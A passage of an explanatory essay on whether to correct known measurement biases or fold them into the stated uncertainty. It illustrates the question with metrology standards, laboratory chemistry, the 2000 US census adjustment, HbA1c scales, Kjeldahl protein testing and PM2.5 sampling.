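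Practice still varies, even within NIST. Its *Standard Operating Procedure for the Assignment of Uncertainty* (2019) allows a calibration laboratory to include a known bias in the uncertainty when finding the cause would take exhaustive studies with little benefit. The bias must be smaller than the combined standard uncertainty, the result must still meet the customer's needs, and the certificate must clearly report the method. The laboratory can add the bias to the expanded uncertainty or, in some cases, divide the bias by √3 and combine it in quadrature, as if it were the limit of a range of equally likely errors.

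For the machine that reads 4.0 µm short, the methods give these results, assuming a normal distribution and a bias of exactly 4.0 µm:

| Treatment of the bias | Interval around the uncorrected reading | Total width | Contains the true length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval shifted | +14.6 / −6.6 µm | 21.2 µm | 95% |
| Added to the expanded uncertainty | ±14.6 µm | 29.2 µm | 98% |
| Squared with the standard uncertainty, then doubled | ±13.3 µm | 26.6 µm | 96% |
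| Squared with the expanded uncertainty | ±11.3 µm | 22.7 µm | 91% |
| Divided by √3, squared with the standard uncertainty, then doubled | ±11.6 µm | 23.1 µm | 92% |

The shifted interval is the narrowest and the only one with the intended coverage. But NIST's size limit prevents the worst results. If the bias equals the combined standard uncertainty, the version with √3 still contains the true value about 90% of the time. A laboratory with a larger bias has to investigate and correct it before issuing calibration data.

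Adding the bias to both sides is wasteful, but it is easy to explain and hard to get wrong. EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, allows it for weighing instruments in its *Calibration Guide No. 18* (2015). The laboratory and its client can agree on a "global uncertainty" that covers the instrument's errors, so the user never has to apply a correction. This is often the expanded uncertainty plus the size of the error, and the guide requires at least 95% coverage over the whole weighing range.

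### One average correction for a whole calibration curve

A balance's error may differ between a light load and a heavy one. Similarly, a temperature sensor's calibration curve gives a different correction, and perhaps a different uncertainty, at each temperature. The GUM accepts in clause F.2.4.5 that calculating and using all of these values may involve "unacceptable expense". It treats this as a special exception to its advice against replacing corrections with larger uncertainties.

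JCGM describes a common shortcut, which is to leave the readings alone and state a single uncertainty equal to the largest expanded uncertainty plus the largest correction anywhere in the range. It recommends using the average correction instead. Let *c*(*t*) be the correction at temperature *t*, over a range from *t*₁ to *t*₂. The average correction is

*c̄* = (1/(*t*₂ − *t*₁)) ∫ *c*(*t*) d*t*,

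with the integral taken from *t*₁ to *t*₂. The laboratory adds *c̄* to every reading. It then calculates one combined standard uncertainty as the square root of

mean *u*²(*y*) + mean *u*²(*c*) + mean (*c*(*t*) − *c̄*)².

All three means are taken over the same range. The first term covers the scatter and other ordinary uncertainty of the readings, and the second covers the uncertainty in determining the corrections. The third covers the error from using the average correction at a temperature that needs a different one.

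Suppose a sensor covers 0 to 100 °C and always reads low. The correction it needs rises linearly from 0.10 °C at 0 °C to 0.50 °C at 100 °C. Each correction has a standard uncertainty of 0.03 °C, and all other sources of uncertainty together contribute 0.08 °C.

The average correction is 0.30 °C. The corrections are spread evenly over a range of 0.40 °C, so their variance is 0.40²/12 = 0.0133. The combined standard uncertainty is √(0.08² + 0.03² + 0.0133) = 0.144 °C, and doubling it gives 0.29 °C.

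The shortcut starts from the expanded uncertainty without the spread, 2 × √(0.08² + 0.03²) = 0.17 °C, and adds the largest correction, 0.50 °C, to give 0.67 °C. Assuming normal distributions, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Reported value | Expanded uncertainty | Coverage at 50 °C | Coverage at 100 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual corrections | Reading + *c*(*t*) | ±0.17 °C | 95% | 95% |
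| Average correction | Reading + 0.30 °C | ±0.29 °C | 99.9% | 85% |
| Largest uncertainty plus largest correction | Reading | ±0.67 °C | over 99.9% | 98% |

Applying the average correction more than halves the stated uncertainty compared with the shortcut, and takes almost no effort because the user adds the same number every time. It also removes the average bias, which under the shortcut leaves readings 0.30 °C too low.

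The average correction works worst at the ends of the range. Averaged over all temperatures, the interval contains the true value about 97% of the time, but at 0 °C and 100 °C it does so only 85% of the time. Someone who uses the sensor only to check boiling water would find that the interval misses the true value far more often than they expect. This example shows why JCGM requires a clear statement that the same correction has been used throughout and of what the uncertainty represents.

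A laboratory that needs at least 95% coverage at every temperature could keep the average correction and add the largest remaining error, 0.20 °C, to the 0.17 °C uncertainty. The total, ±0.37 °C, is still just over half the shortcut's uncertainty.

### When the cost argument holds

The argument depends on knowing the bias. To shift the machine's interval, the factory still has to measure a reference standard, estimate the bias at −4.0 µm and work out how uncertain that estimate is, just as it would to correct the readings. The cost of applying corrections can justify leaving the readings uncorrected, but it can't justify leaving the bias unestimated. This is a problem for AI capability scores when stronger elicitation of a model is too expensive, because the bias then goes unestimated.

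The bias must also be small compared with the tolerance, especially if the factory uses a symmetric interval. With the specification of ±42.4 µm, replacing the shifted interval with the symmetric ±14.6 µm narrows the range of acceptable readings from 63.6 to 55.6 µm. If the specification were ±15 µm, the range would shrink from 8.8 to 0.8 µm, and the factory would reject nearly everything it made. A few thousand handwritten corrections might then cost less than the rejected parts.

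Disclosure matters even when every unit meets its specification, because averaging does not remove a shared bias. A customer who averages measurements of the same position from 100 of the indicators still has the full 0.5% bias, but could subtract it if the manufacturer had stated it.

Finally, the resulting interval has to be narrow enough for the person using the measurement, who may not be the person saving the money. EURAMET's arrangement addresses this by having the laboratory and the client agree on the global uncertainty. A factory that decides on its own to skip corrections has no such agreement with a customer who later needs a tighter tolerance, so it should keep the original readings and the estimated bias in case the correction becomes worth making.

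## Second reason: the correction is unreliable

The factory had a fairly good estimate of its machine's bias because it could measure a reference standard of the same length as its parts. Analytical chemists, who measure how much of a substance a sample contains, often have a poorer estimate. Suppose a laboratory tests soil for lead and checks its method on a *reference material*, a powdered clay with a certified content of 10 mg of lead per kilogram. The laboratory measures 8 mg/kg, a bias of −2 mg/kg. It then measures 50 mg/kg in a peaty garden soil.

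The right correction depends on how the lead was lost. If a fixed amount stays behind on the glassware, the peat contains 52 mg/kg. If the acid dissolves only four fifths of the lead, the peat contains 50/0.8 = 62.5 mg/kg. If clay binds lead in a way that peat does not, the original 50 mg/kg is correct. Pavese (2012), in *Corrections and Input Quantities in GUM-Compliant Models*, quotes a warning from the chemical literature that it may be unsafe to correct results for one material using studies of another when the mechanism is unknown. In such cases, NIST advises reporting the uncorrected measurement and adjusting the uncertainty instead.

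### Eurachem's decision steps

The chemists' case appears in a short form in Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias* (2017), a two-page leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry. Eurachem accepts the GUM's assumption and takes it to mean that a laboratory should look for sources of bias while it is still developing a method, and remove or reduce them then. The decision steps deal with whatever bias is left:

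1. If the bias is small, leave it alone, because removing it and correcting for it both take resources.
2. If it is not negligible, try to eliminate it by changing the method.
3. If that is impossible or impractical, find out whether a rule requires or forbids a correction.
4. If the choice is free, consider correcting only if the laboratory can determine the bias reliably and has a correction that suits every kind of sample the method covers. Eurachem does not generally recommend correcting a bias of unknown cause.
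5. Correct only if this usefully reduces the uncertainty.
6. If a significant bias stays in the result, the options include reporting it separately, allowing for it in the uncertainty, and taking no action.

Elimination sensibly comes before correction. If the acid is too weak, a stronger one will dissolve the lead in both the peat and the clay, so the laboratory no longer has to guess how the two compare. The last step, "no action", is the weakest. Eurachem admits that clear guidance is difficult here, and the step is hard to reconcile with the GUM because the laboratory has by then found a significant effect and decided to leave it in.

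The cause of a bias may be well understood and the correction still too rough to report. *Measurement Uncertainty Guide* (Gulati and Becker, 2026), written for laboratories accredited by the College of American Pathologists, gives the example of potassium in blood. Red cells that burst during the blood draw release potassium and raise the result. One formula subtracts 0.004 mmol/L for each unit on an index of how many cells have burst, so it lowers the result by 0.4 mmol/L for a sample with an index of 100. The study behind the example recommends using the formula to identify patients at risk and repeat their test as soon as possible. The correction then leads to a better measurement, which Eurachem would prefer anyway.

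### When correcting adds more error than it removes

Eurachem's fifth step has a simple mathematical basis. Let *u*₀ be the standard uncertainty from everything except the bias, *b* the true bias, and *u*(*b*) the standard uncertainty of the laboratory's estimate of it. If the laboratory leaves its result alone, the mean squared error is

*u*₀² + *b*².

If it subtracts the estimated bias, the true bias disappears but the error of the estimate takes its place. As long as that error is independent of the others, the mean squared error becomes

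*u*₀² + *u*(*b*)².

The *u*₀² is the same in both, so correcting helps when the size of the bias, |*b*|, is greater than *u*(*b*).

Medical laboratories have the same rule. Vandra (2026), in *Investigating the Variable Component of the Systematic Error, a Neglected Error Parameter*, treats as a basic principle that calibration cannot efficiently correct a bias smaller than the uncertainty of the bias value. *When bias becomes part of imprecision* (2024) applies the rule to new batches of reagent. If the uncertainty of the correction for a batch is larger than the bias, the laboratory should reject the batch, or use it uncorrected if patients are better served by an imperfect test.

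The difficulty is that nobody knows *b*. The laboratory has only an estimate, *b̂*, and the square of the estimate is too large on average. If the operator repeated the whole bias study many times, *b̂*² would average *b*² + *u*(*b*)², because the errors in the estimate add to its square whichever way they go. A fairer estimate of *b*² is therefore *b̂*² − *u*(*b*)². Requiring this to be greater than *u*(*b*)² gives

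|*b̂*| > √2 *u*(*b*) ≈ 1.41 *u*(*b*).

For the machine that reads short, *b̂* is −4.0 µm and *u*(*b*) is 1.7 µm. The operator should correct for any estimated bias larger than 2.4 µm in magnitude, and this one is well above that. With *u*₀ at 5.0 µm, the typical error is about 6.2 µm for the raw reading and 5.3 µm for the corrected one.

The GUM's reasoning gave 6.6 µm for the raw reading instead of 6.2 µm because the two approaches average over different things. Someone who had no idea beforehand how large the bias might be would treat −4.0 µm as the middle of the possible values. The average of *b*² over those values is *b̂*² + *u*(*b*)², which is always greater than *u*(*b*)², so on this view correcting always helps. The 1.41 rule instead averages over repeated studies of a machine with one fixed bias. In those studies the estimates are too large as often as they are too small, but their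 squares are too large on average. Leaving an unreliable estimate unused is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think the true bias is smaller than estimated. There often is, because most laboratories have already removed the large biases they could find.

### A bias measured in one material

For the chemist, *u*(*b*) has to include the doubt about whether clay and peat behave alike. Suppose the method's bias varies from one kind of soil to another, with a standard deviation *s* around an average of *b*. The laboratory measures the bias in *n* reference materials, with a standard uncertainty *v* for each, and corrects every sample by the average. If the materials are a fair selection of the soils it tests, the mean squared errors are

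uncorrected: *u*₀² + *s*² + *b*²

corrected: *u*₀² + *s*² + (*s*² + *v*²)/*n*.

The variation between soils, *s*², appears in both lines and makes every result less certain. It counts against correcting only through the last term, because a laboratory that has tested a single material cannot distinguish the average bias from that material's peculiarities.

Suppose the clay gives a bias of −20%, with *v* at 3%, and biases differ between soils with a standard deviation of 15%. The uncertainty of the estimate is then √(15² + 3²) = 15.3%. Under the 1.41 rule, the estimate would have to exceed 21.6% to justify a correction, so the laboratory should leave its results uncorrected. If it tests five materials and they also average −20%, the uncertainty falls to 6.8% and the threshold to 9.7%, so it should correct. Eurachem's requirement that the bias be consistent across all samples is therefore stricter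 than necessary for reducing the average squared error. A laboratory can often make an unreliable correction reliable by buying more reference materials, and its reason for not correcting is then their cost.

### Waiting for a significant result

Many laboratories first test whether a bias is statistically significant, and correct it only if the estimate is more than about twice its standard uncertainty. For the machine, this test would leave every estimate below 3.4 µm uncorrected, including those between 2.4 and 3.4 µm that the 1.41 rule would correct. A true bias of 3.4 µm would pass the test only half the time, and one of 1.7 µm about one time in six.

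The test also favours careless work, because a poor bias study makes it easier to say that there is no bias to correct. If the operator had taken four readings of the reference standard instead of 15, *u*(*b*) would have been 2.1 µm and the same estimate of −4.0 µm would have counted as not significant.

Any rule that decides whether to correct based on the estimate has a further drawback. The table shows the typical error remaining from the bias under four policies, assuming normally distributed estimates. All figures are multiples of *u*(*b*).

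| True bias | Never correct | Always correct | Correct if the estimate exceeds 1.41 | Correct if the estimate exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

Both of the rules that depend on the estimate do better than always correcting only when the true bias is smaller than *u*(*b*). When the true bias equals *u*(*b*), they do worse than either always correcting or never correcting, because the estimate of a small bias exceeds the threshold mainly when it exaggerates the bias. With the threshold at 2 and a true bias equal to *u*(*b*), the corrections that are made average about two and a half times the right size. For a machine with a true bias of −1.7 µm, that average would be 4.2 µm, close to the figure that the operator found.

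The 1.41 rule is the better of the two over most of the range, but it is still only for cases where the choice is between the whole correction and none.

### Studies that compare the treatments

A bias that is not statistically significant may still exist, and a laboratory that ignores it will understate its uncertainty. Maroto, Boqué and Riu (2002), in *Should non-significant bias be included in the uncertainty budget?*, used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a process many times with random inputs, to model laboratories checking biased procedures and then using them on later samples. They concluded that a laboratory should include a non-significant bias as a component of uncertainty when the uncertainty of the bias is at least 30% of the overall uncertainty.

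If both of those are standard uncertainties, a component at the 30% cut-off adds only about 5% to the total, so the cut-off is strict. The machine's component, 1.7 µm out of 5.3 µm, is just above it, so the operator would have had to include it even if the estimated bias had been too small to be significant.

A later simulation, *Effect of non-significant proportional bias in the final measurement uncertainty*, covered biases that grow in proportion to the concentration. Maroto, Boqué and colleagues (2003) found that ignoring a non-significant bias of this kind can understate the uncertainty when the bias contributes more than 20% of the total, and especially when it contributes more than 50%.

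O'Donnell and Hibbert (2005), in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*, compared every sensible combination of correcting the result and enlarging its uncertainty, both for biases judged significant and for those judged not. They ran 125,000 iterations over a range of biases, using Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the random inputs evenly over their possible values. They judged each combination by how often the reported interval contained the true value. Estimating the bias and always correcting for it was the best policy at every size of bias, which goes against the habit of correcting only when the bias is significant.

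For laboratories that will not correct a significant bias, O'Donnell and Hibbert found it best to add the size of the bias to the expanded uncertainty. This treatment gave the machine an interval of ±14.6 µm. A critic later asked whether laboratories need to account for this kind of bias at all. In *Reply to "Do we really need to account for run bias"*, O'Donnell and Hibbert (2007) defended combining the scatter of repeated results with the uncertainty of the bias, arguing that this gives a realistic uncertainty instead of a "safe" one.

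Frenkel, Farrance and Badrick (2019), in *Bias in analytical chemistry*, reviewed the procedures for including an uncorrected bias in the uncertainty and still favoured correcting wherever possible. They also found that laboratories often calculate the uncertainty of the bias, *u*(*b*), from an incomplete formula. That would undermine the rules above, which all depend on *u*(*b*). For instance, an operator who counted only the scatter of the 15 readings would put *u*(*b*) at 0.77 µm instead of 1.7 µm and trust the correction far too much.

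These results are good evidence against routine use of the significance test, but weaker evidence about the garden soil, because a simulation includes only the sources of uncertainty its designers put into it. The chemist worries that the reference material may differ from the sample in some way nobody has thought of.

### When the bias keeps moving

The bias of a blood test in a hospital laboratory changes from week to week. Vandra attributes this to reagents that slowly degrade and recalibrations that each introduce a small error, and points out that adding a constant cannot correct an error that varies. Vandra also argues that by the time the laboratory gets its result from an outside quality check, the measured bias is already out of date.

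Such movements are also hard to see. In one of Vandra's simulations, 1,000 results had random scatter with a standard deviation of 1, and the second half also had a constant shift. A shift of 2 raised the overall standard deviation to 1.43. A shift of 1, as large as the scatter, raised it by only 12%. Vandra thinks a laboratory could track the moving bias accurately, but at far too high a cost.

Medical laboratories usually treat small biases as part of the scatter. Under the international specification ISO/TS 20914, a laboratory first decides whether a bias is large enough to matter medically. If it is, the manufacturer has to fix the problem or the laboratory has to correct for it in the meantime, and the total uncertainty includes the uncertainty of the correction. If it isn't, the laboratory leaves the bias uncorrected. Each new batch of reagent brings a different bias, so over a long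 enough period the scatter in control sample results includes these biases. According to *When bias becomes part of imprecision*, adding a separate term for bias would then count it twice.

This works for a doctor who sees results from many batches over several years. It is less reassuring for a patient whose only test used a bad batch, because the bias in that result is fixed. The paper instead addresses the risk that a doctor might mistake a change of batch for a change in the patient. It therefore proposes that the standard deviation between batches should always be smaller than the standard deviation within a batch, and about 2.4 times smaller if a typical patient has six or more tests on the same batch.

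Sometimes a laboratory is unsure what to compare its results with. In an invented example from Gulati and Becker, three antibody methods for measuring vitamin D average 23, 24 and 20 on the same material, and mass spectrometry averages 19. A laboratory using the first method has a bias of +4 against mass spectrometry but only +1.5 against the average of all four. Gulati and Becker warn that the consensus among laboratories is not necessarily the true value. They make no correction and give an interval from 17 to 26, wide enough to cover all the methods and their scatter.

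### The correction that would have misled: the 2000 US census

The clearest case of an unreliable correction comes from the 2000 US census. The Census Bureau planned to check its count with a separate survey, the Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation, and to adjust the figures for most official purposes if adjusting would improve them. It would not have adjusted the figures used to divide seats in Congress among the states.

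The survey compared two samples. Interviewers made an independent list of people in selected areas, and the Bureau worked out what share of them it could match to a census record. It also checked a sample of census records to see what share were correct, since some were duplicates or entries for people who lived elsewhere. In simplified form,

estimated population = census count × (share of records correct) / (share of people matched).

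Suppose the census lists 1,000 people, 96% of its records are correct, and it counted 95% of the people on the independent list. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.96/0.95 = 1,011, so the census has missed about 1%. If only 94% of the records are correct, the estimate becomes 989, and the census has counted about 1% too many. An error of two percentage points in one share can therefore reverse the direction of the correction.

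Something like this happened. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Technical Assessment of A.C.E. Revision II* (2003) gives these results for people living in households, where a negative undercount means that the census counted too many:

| Estimate | Net undercount | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First survey results, March 2001 | 1.18% | 0.13 |
| Preliminary revision, October 2001 | 0.06% | 0.18 |
| Full revision (Revision II) | −0.49% | 0.20 |

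The first survey missed many duplicates and other wrong entries. The full revision put their number 4.7 million higher. Fenstermaker and Haines (2002), in *Summary of Estimated Net Coverage*, call the original estimates unacceptable.

In March 2001, however, the correction would have passed every test described above. The estimated undercount was 3.26 million people, more than eight times its standard error of 378,000. If the full revision is right, the census had counted 1.33 million people too many, and adding the 3.26 million would have made the figure 4.59 million too high. The 1.41 rule would have stopped the adjustment only if the standard error had been about 2.3 million, six times the Bureau's figure.

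A second method, demographic analysis, estimates the population from records of births, deaths and migration, and it initially indicated that the census had overcounted by 0.7%. *Summary of Accuracy and Coverage Evaluation for Census 2000* (Mulry, 2006) reports that the two methods had agreed to within 0.2 percentage points in 1980 and 1990. This time the Bureau could not explain the discrepancy before its deadline, so it left the census figures unadjusted. Demographic analysis had problems too, and its later estimate was an undercount of about 340,000 people. If that estimate is correct, the adjusted figure would still have been almost 3 million too high.

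The Bureau faced the question again in 2003, when it had the much improved revision and had to choose a starting point for its yearly population estimates. About $200 billion a year in federal funds depended partly on those estimates. A comparison of mean squared errors favoured the adjusted figures for almost every grouping of areas, though not for the population totals of places with at least 100,000 people. But according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decision on Intercensal Population Estimates* (2003), the Bureau did not rely on that result, because the comparison left out biases in the adjustment that nobody could estimate.

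One of these concerned people whom the census and the survey were both likely to miss. The Bureau allowed for them by using the ratio of men to women from demographic analysis. Without this allowance, the estimated overcount for the whole population would have been 1.12% instead of 0.49%, and non-Hispanic Black people would have had an estimated overcount of 0.53% instead of an undercount of 1.84%. The revised estimates for young children also differed from those of demographic analysis, even though birth records for that age group are good. The Bureau also assumed that people with similar characteristics had the same chance of being counted wherever they lived, which is doubtful in a small town with unusual local conditions. The chemist had the same problem with clay and peat. The Bureau accepted that adjusting might improve accuracy on average, but had no confidence that it would do so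 for individual counties and towns.

Leaving the count unadjusted also favored some groups over others. By the Bureau's own revised estimates, the census had counted 1.13% too many non-Hispanic White people and 1.84% too few non-Hispanic Black people, and both errors were statistically significant. The first decision not to adjust looks right on any of the later evidence. The last one is more debatable, because adjusting would probably have improved the count on average, but the Bureau feared large errors in particular places.

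### Correcting part of the way

The GUM's reply to the argument from unreliability is that a laboratory that makes no correction is in effect estimating the bias as zero, and that this estimate needs as much justification as any other. Doubt about the size of a bias is a reason to state a larger uncertainty. It justifies a smaller correction only to the extent that it makes smaller biases more likely, and the correction should then shrink, but not necessarily to zero.

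Suppose the operator knows from experience that the biases of machines like this one are centred on zero, with a standard deviation τ. The operator's own study gives the estimate *b̂* with standard uncertainty *u*(*b*). If both distributions are normal, the best estimate of the bias is *w b̂*, where

*w* = τ² / (τ² + *u*(*b*)²),

and its standard uncertainty is √*w* × *u*(*b*). The less reliable the study, the smaller the share of the estimate that the operator applies. For the estimate of −4.0 µm:

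| Usual spread of such biases, τ | Share applied, *w* | Correction | Standard uncertainty of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 µm | 26% | +1.0 µm | 0.9 µm |
| 3.0 µm | 76% | +3.0 µm | 1.5 µm |
| 10 µm | 97% | +3.9 µm | 1.7 µm |

Partial correction avoids most of the extra error caused by waiting for a threshold. If the operator always applies 80% of the estimate, the typical error left from the bias is 0.80, 0.82, 0.89, 1.00 and 1.13 times *u*(*b*) for true biases of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times *u*(*b*). For true biases between 1 and 3 times *u*(*b*), partial correction is better than either threshold rule and at least as good as correcting in full. It does worse with very large biases, because a fifth of the bias always stays in the result.

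The weak point is τ, because two laboratories with identical readings but different experience will choose different values for it and report different results for the same sample. This is a problem if a buyer relies on one result and a seller on the other. Reporting the correction and its source, as JCGM advises, reduces the harm.

Pavese's deeper objection is that enlarging the uncertainty for an untrusted correction is much less serious than altering the measured value. When national laboratories compare their standards and find a difference that nobody can explain, they keep their values and enlarge their uncertainties. This is sensible, and consistent with the GUM, when nobody can tell which laboratory is wrong, but not when the evidence points in one direction, as with the leaning gauge.

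Pavese doubts that positive and negative effects often cancel as completely as a zero correction requires. He proposes treating a correction as one more input to the measurement model, with a probability distribution whose mean is zero only when there is a reason for it to be. This again leads to partial correction.

For the garden soil, the laboratory has one reference material, which gives an estimated bias of −20%, with an uncertainty of 15.3% about how well the material represents soils in general. If the average biases of similar methods have a standard deviation of 15%, the laboratory should apply about half of the estimated correction. The corrected result for the peat is then about 55 mg/kg, with a standard uncertainty from the bias of roughly 18%, mostly due to differences between soils. Leaving the result at 50 mg/kg would raise the typical error from the bias only to about 21%.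 When a correction is this doubtful, the laboratory loses little by omitting it, provided it states the 21%. If it reports 50 mg/kg with only the scatter of its repeated readings, anyone deciding whether the garden is safe will be far too confident in the result.

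## Third reason: the method defines the quantity

The chemist with the garden soil did not know how much lead the acid had left behind. This doesn't matter to a client who wants to know how much lead that particular acid treatment extracts, rather than how much the soil holds in total. The result needs no correction for the remaining lead, because that lead is not part of the quantity the client wants measured.

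Much routine measurement works this way. A *method-defined measurand* is one defined by a documented and widely accepted procedure, and only results from the same procedure are comparable. CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement standards in chemistry and biology, takes this definition from an ISO standard, whose examples include extractable lead in soil, crude fibre in food, impact toughness and enzyme activity.

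To measure fat in food, for example, a laboratory washes a sample with a solvent, evaporates the solvent and weighs what remains. Ether removes the loose fat but leaves some that clings to protein and starch. Boiling the sample in acid first frees more of it, so the same biscuit can have a different fat content under each method. Crude fibre is roughly what survives boiling in dilute acid and then in dilute alkali, while newer measures of dietary fibre use enzymes to imitate digestion and usually give higher figures. Fine-particle pollution, or PM2.5, has no sharp natural boundary either, so the sampler defines it. PM2.5 is the mass that collects on the filter of a sampler whose inlet lets through half of the particles 2.5 µm across, more of the smaller ones and fewer of the larger.

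### Method bias and laboratory bias

Let *Q* be the quantity people ultimately care about, *M* the average result of the procedure when someone performs it perfectly, and *y* the average result that a particular laboratory gets. Then

*y* − *Q* = (*y* − *M*) + (*M* − *Q*).

The first bracket is the laboratory's bias and the second is the method's bias. Suppose a biscuit contains 20.0 g of fat per 100 g, a proper ether extraction yields 18.5 g, and a laboratory that stops its extractions too early gets 17.9 g. The laboratory bias is −0.6 g and the method bias is −1.5 g. The result needs a correction of 2.1 g if the measurand is total fat, but 0.6 g if it is ether-extractable fat. In the second case, the laboratory would do better to run the extraction for the full time.

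Eurachem makes the same distinction in its leaflet on bias. For a method-defined measurand, the method bias is zero by definition, but the laboratory bias still counts. The clay reference material in the soil example therefore still matters. If its certified value of 10 mg/kg came from the same acid treatment, a laboratory that finds 8 mg/kg is performing the treatment badly, and calling the result "extractable lead" does not remove that bias.

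Hardness is the GUM's own example. On the Rockwell C scale, a machine presses a hard point into a block of metal five times, and the hardness index is 100 minus the average depth in units of 0.002 mm. An average depth of 0.072 mm is 36 units, so the index is 64. Hardness has no value apart from a test like this, yet the GUM includes a correction. Each country keeps a standard machine, and the laboratory compares its machine with the standard one by using both to indent the same block. A machine that presses 0.002 mm too deep makes every block look one point too soft, so the laboratory has to add a point.

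The combined standard uncertainty in the example is 0.55 points. The national machine and the incomplete definition of hardness together contribute 0.5 points, which is 81% of the variance. Even a laboratory with a perfect machine of its own could not reduce the uncertainty below 0.5 points.

### What the GUM allows

According to clause 3.1.3 of the GUM, the required accuracy determines how fully to specify the measurand, as with the temperature of the factory's 100 mm part. In Annex D's example, the measurand is the thickness of a sheet of material at a stated temperature. The operator measures the sheet with a micrometer, which squeezes it slightly, in a room that is not quite at that temperature. The operator then corrects for the squeeze and the temperature, because both make the measured thickness differ from the specified one. If the specification were instead "thickness under a micrometer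 pressing with this force", as is common for paper and cloth, the squeeze would be part of the quantity, and correcting for it would introduce an error.

A correction therefore brings the result to the measurand as specified, and JCGM does not forbid including the procedure in the specification. Clause 3.1.3 covers how much detail the specification needs, but not which quantity to specify. It assumes that the person who ordered the measurement knows what they want. JCGM treats a loose specification as a source of uncertainty. If the sheet is thicker in one place than another and nobody has said where to measure, the thickness has an "intrinsic" uncertainty that no instrument can reduce.

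JCGM's warning in clause F.2.5 that other methods might give different but equally valid results counts against defining the quantity by its method. JCGM accepts there that the choice of method may be the largest component of uncertainty. Writing the method into the definition sets that component to zero. This does no harm to a buyer comparing two biscuits that were both measured by ether extraction, but it misleads a buyer who takes 18.5 g to be all the fat in the biscuit.

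### HbA1c: a scale that reads high

Glucose in the blood attaches to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, called glycated haemoglobin or HbA1c, reflects a person's average glucose over the previous two or three months, and doctors use it to judge how well a patient's diabetes is controlled.

Two large trials, the American DCCT and the British UKPDS, showed that the risk of complications is directly related to HbA1c. But Little's *Glycated Hemoglobin Standardization* reports that in 1993 results were not comparable between methods or laboratories, which made a treatment target hard to apply. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) in the United States set out to align every laboratory's results with those of the trials.

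The method behind the trials could not separate HbA1c from some other products in the blood, so it counted them too. The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) later defined HbA1c strictly, as haemoglobin with glucose attached at one particular place, and developed a reference method that measures only that. NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c* gives the relation between the two scales, both in per cent:

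NGSP = 0.9148 × IFCC + 2.152.

For blood with 5.3% HbA1c by the reference method, this gives 4.85 + 2.15 = 7.0%. By NGSP's equation, the gap narrows as HbA1c rises, from 1.9 points at an IFCC value of 3.1% to 1.2 points at 10.8%, so no single constant would correct it, although NGSP describes its results as consistently 1.5 to 2 points higher.

Sweden and Japan had scales of their own, and NGSP's conversion factors put the same blood at four different values:

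| IFCC reference method | Swedish scale | Japanese scale | US scale (NGSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| 5.3% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 7.0% |
| 7.0% | 7.8% | 8.2% | 8.6% |

If the measurand is the true share of glycated haemoglobin, the US scale has a large bias that is well measured and easy to correct. It is still left uncorrected because doctors compare the result with a target, commonly 7%, that comes from the trials and is on the trials' scale.

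Suppose a laboratory switched to the more accurate numbers without telling anyone. A patient at 8.6% on the old scale would now get a result of 7.0%, and the doctor would conclude that treatment was working. But NGSP's equation for average glucose in milligrams per decilitre, 28.7 × HbA1c − 46.7, gives about 199 for this patient's old-scale result, compared with 154 for someone who really is at the 7.0% target. The corrected number would lead to worse treatment unless every guideline, doctor and patient switched to a target of 5.3% at the same time.

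Some countries have moved the target. In 2007 the IFCC recommended reporting HbA1c in millimoles per mole, so that 7.0% on the US scale becomes 53, a number nobody is likely to mistake for a percentage. Some countries now report only the new units and some report both, while the United States kept percentages. In MDedge's *HbA1c Expressed as 'Estimated Average Glucose'*, the diabetes researcher David Nathan cites a Swedish study in which patients' diabetes control suffered after laboratories changed units. This is weak evidence, and Nathan thought the IFCC's plan would be confusing, but it is the kind of harm one would expect.

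The old scale is the wrong one for other purposes. *Estimation of the hemoglobin glycation rate constant* estimated how fast glucose attaches to haemoglobin, so it converted its HbA1c results to IFCC units before calculating anything. At 7.0% the US figure overstates the amount of HbA1c by about a third. A doctor whose target is on the same scale can tolerate that error, but it would have made the calculated rate wrong.

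HbA1c also shows how hard it is to evaluate a method's uncertainty without a reference method, which supports JCGM's warning about methods that nobody has invented yet. Before the reference method existed, someone could have averaged the American, Japanese and Swedish results for the blood in the middle row and found 6.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Doubling that standard deviation would have given an interval from 5.7 to 7.5%, which excludes the later reference value of 5.3%. All three older methods counted other substances along with HbA1c, so their results were all too high.

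### Protein that isn't protein, and particles that evaporate

The HbA1c scale measures somewhat more than it should, but by a predictable amount. Other procedures are less dependably related to what people care about.

Laboratories commonly measure protein in food by the Kjeldahl method, which determines nitrogen. Because nitrogen makes up a fairly constant share of protein, they multiply the nitrogen content by an agreed factor that depends on the food. A flour with 2.0% nitrogen has 12.5% protein with the general factor of 6.25, but 11.4% with the factor of 5.70 usual for wheat. CCQM, which decides which quantities qualify for international comparisons between national laboratories, lists Kjeldahl protein as not qualifying because the result depends on these factors.

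The method also counts nitrogen from any source as protein. Melamine, an industrial chemical, is two thirds nitrogen by weight, so with the usual milk factor of 6.38, one gram of it counts as about 4.2 g of protein. In 2008 it emerged that suppliers in China had been watering down milk and adding melamine to restore the protein reading. Infants died as a result. The laboratories could have performed the test perfectly and still passed the milk.

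In many cities, part of the fine-particle mass is ammonium nitrate, which evaporates in warm conditions, sometimes before the laboratory has weighed the filter. For example, two cities could each have 12 µg of fine particles per cubic metre of air, 4 µg of it nitrate. If a tenth of the nitrate evaporates in the cool city and three quarters in the warm one, the measured concentrations are 11.6 and 9.0 µg per cubic metre. Under a limit of 10 µg, the warm city complies and the cool one doesn't, although people in both breathe air with the same concentration of fine particles.

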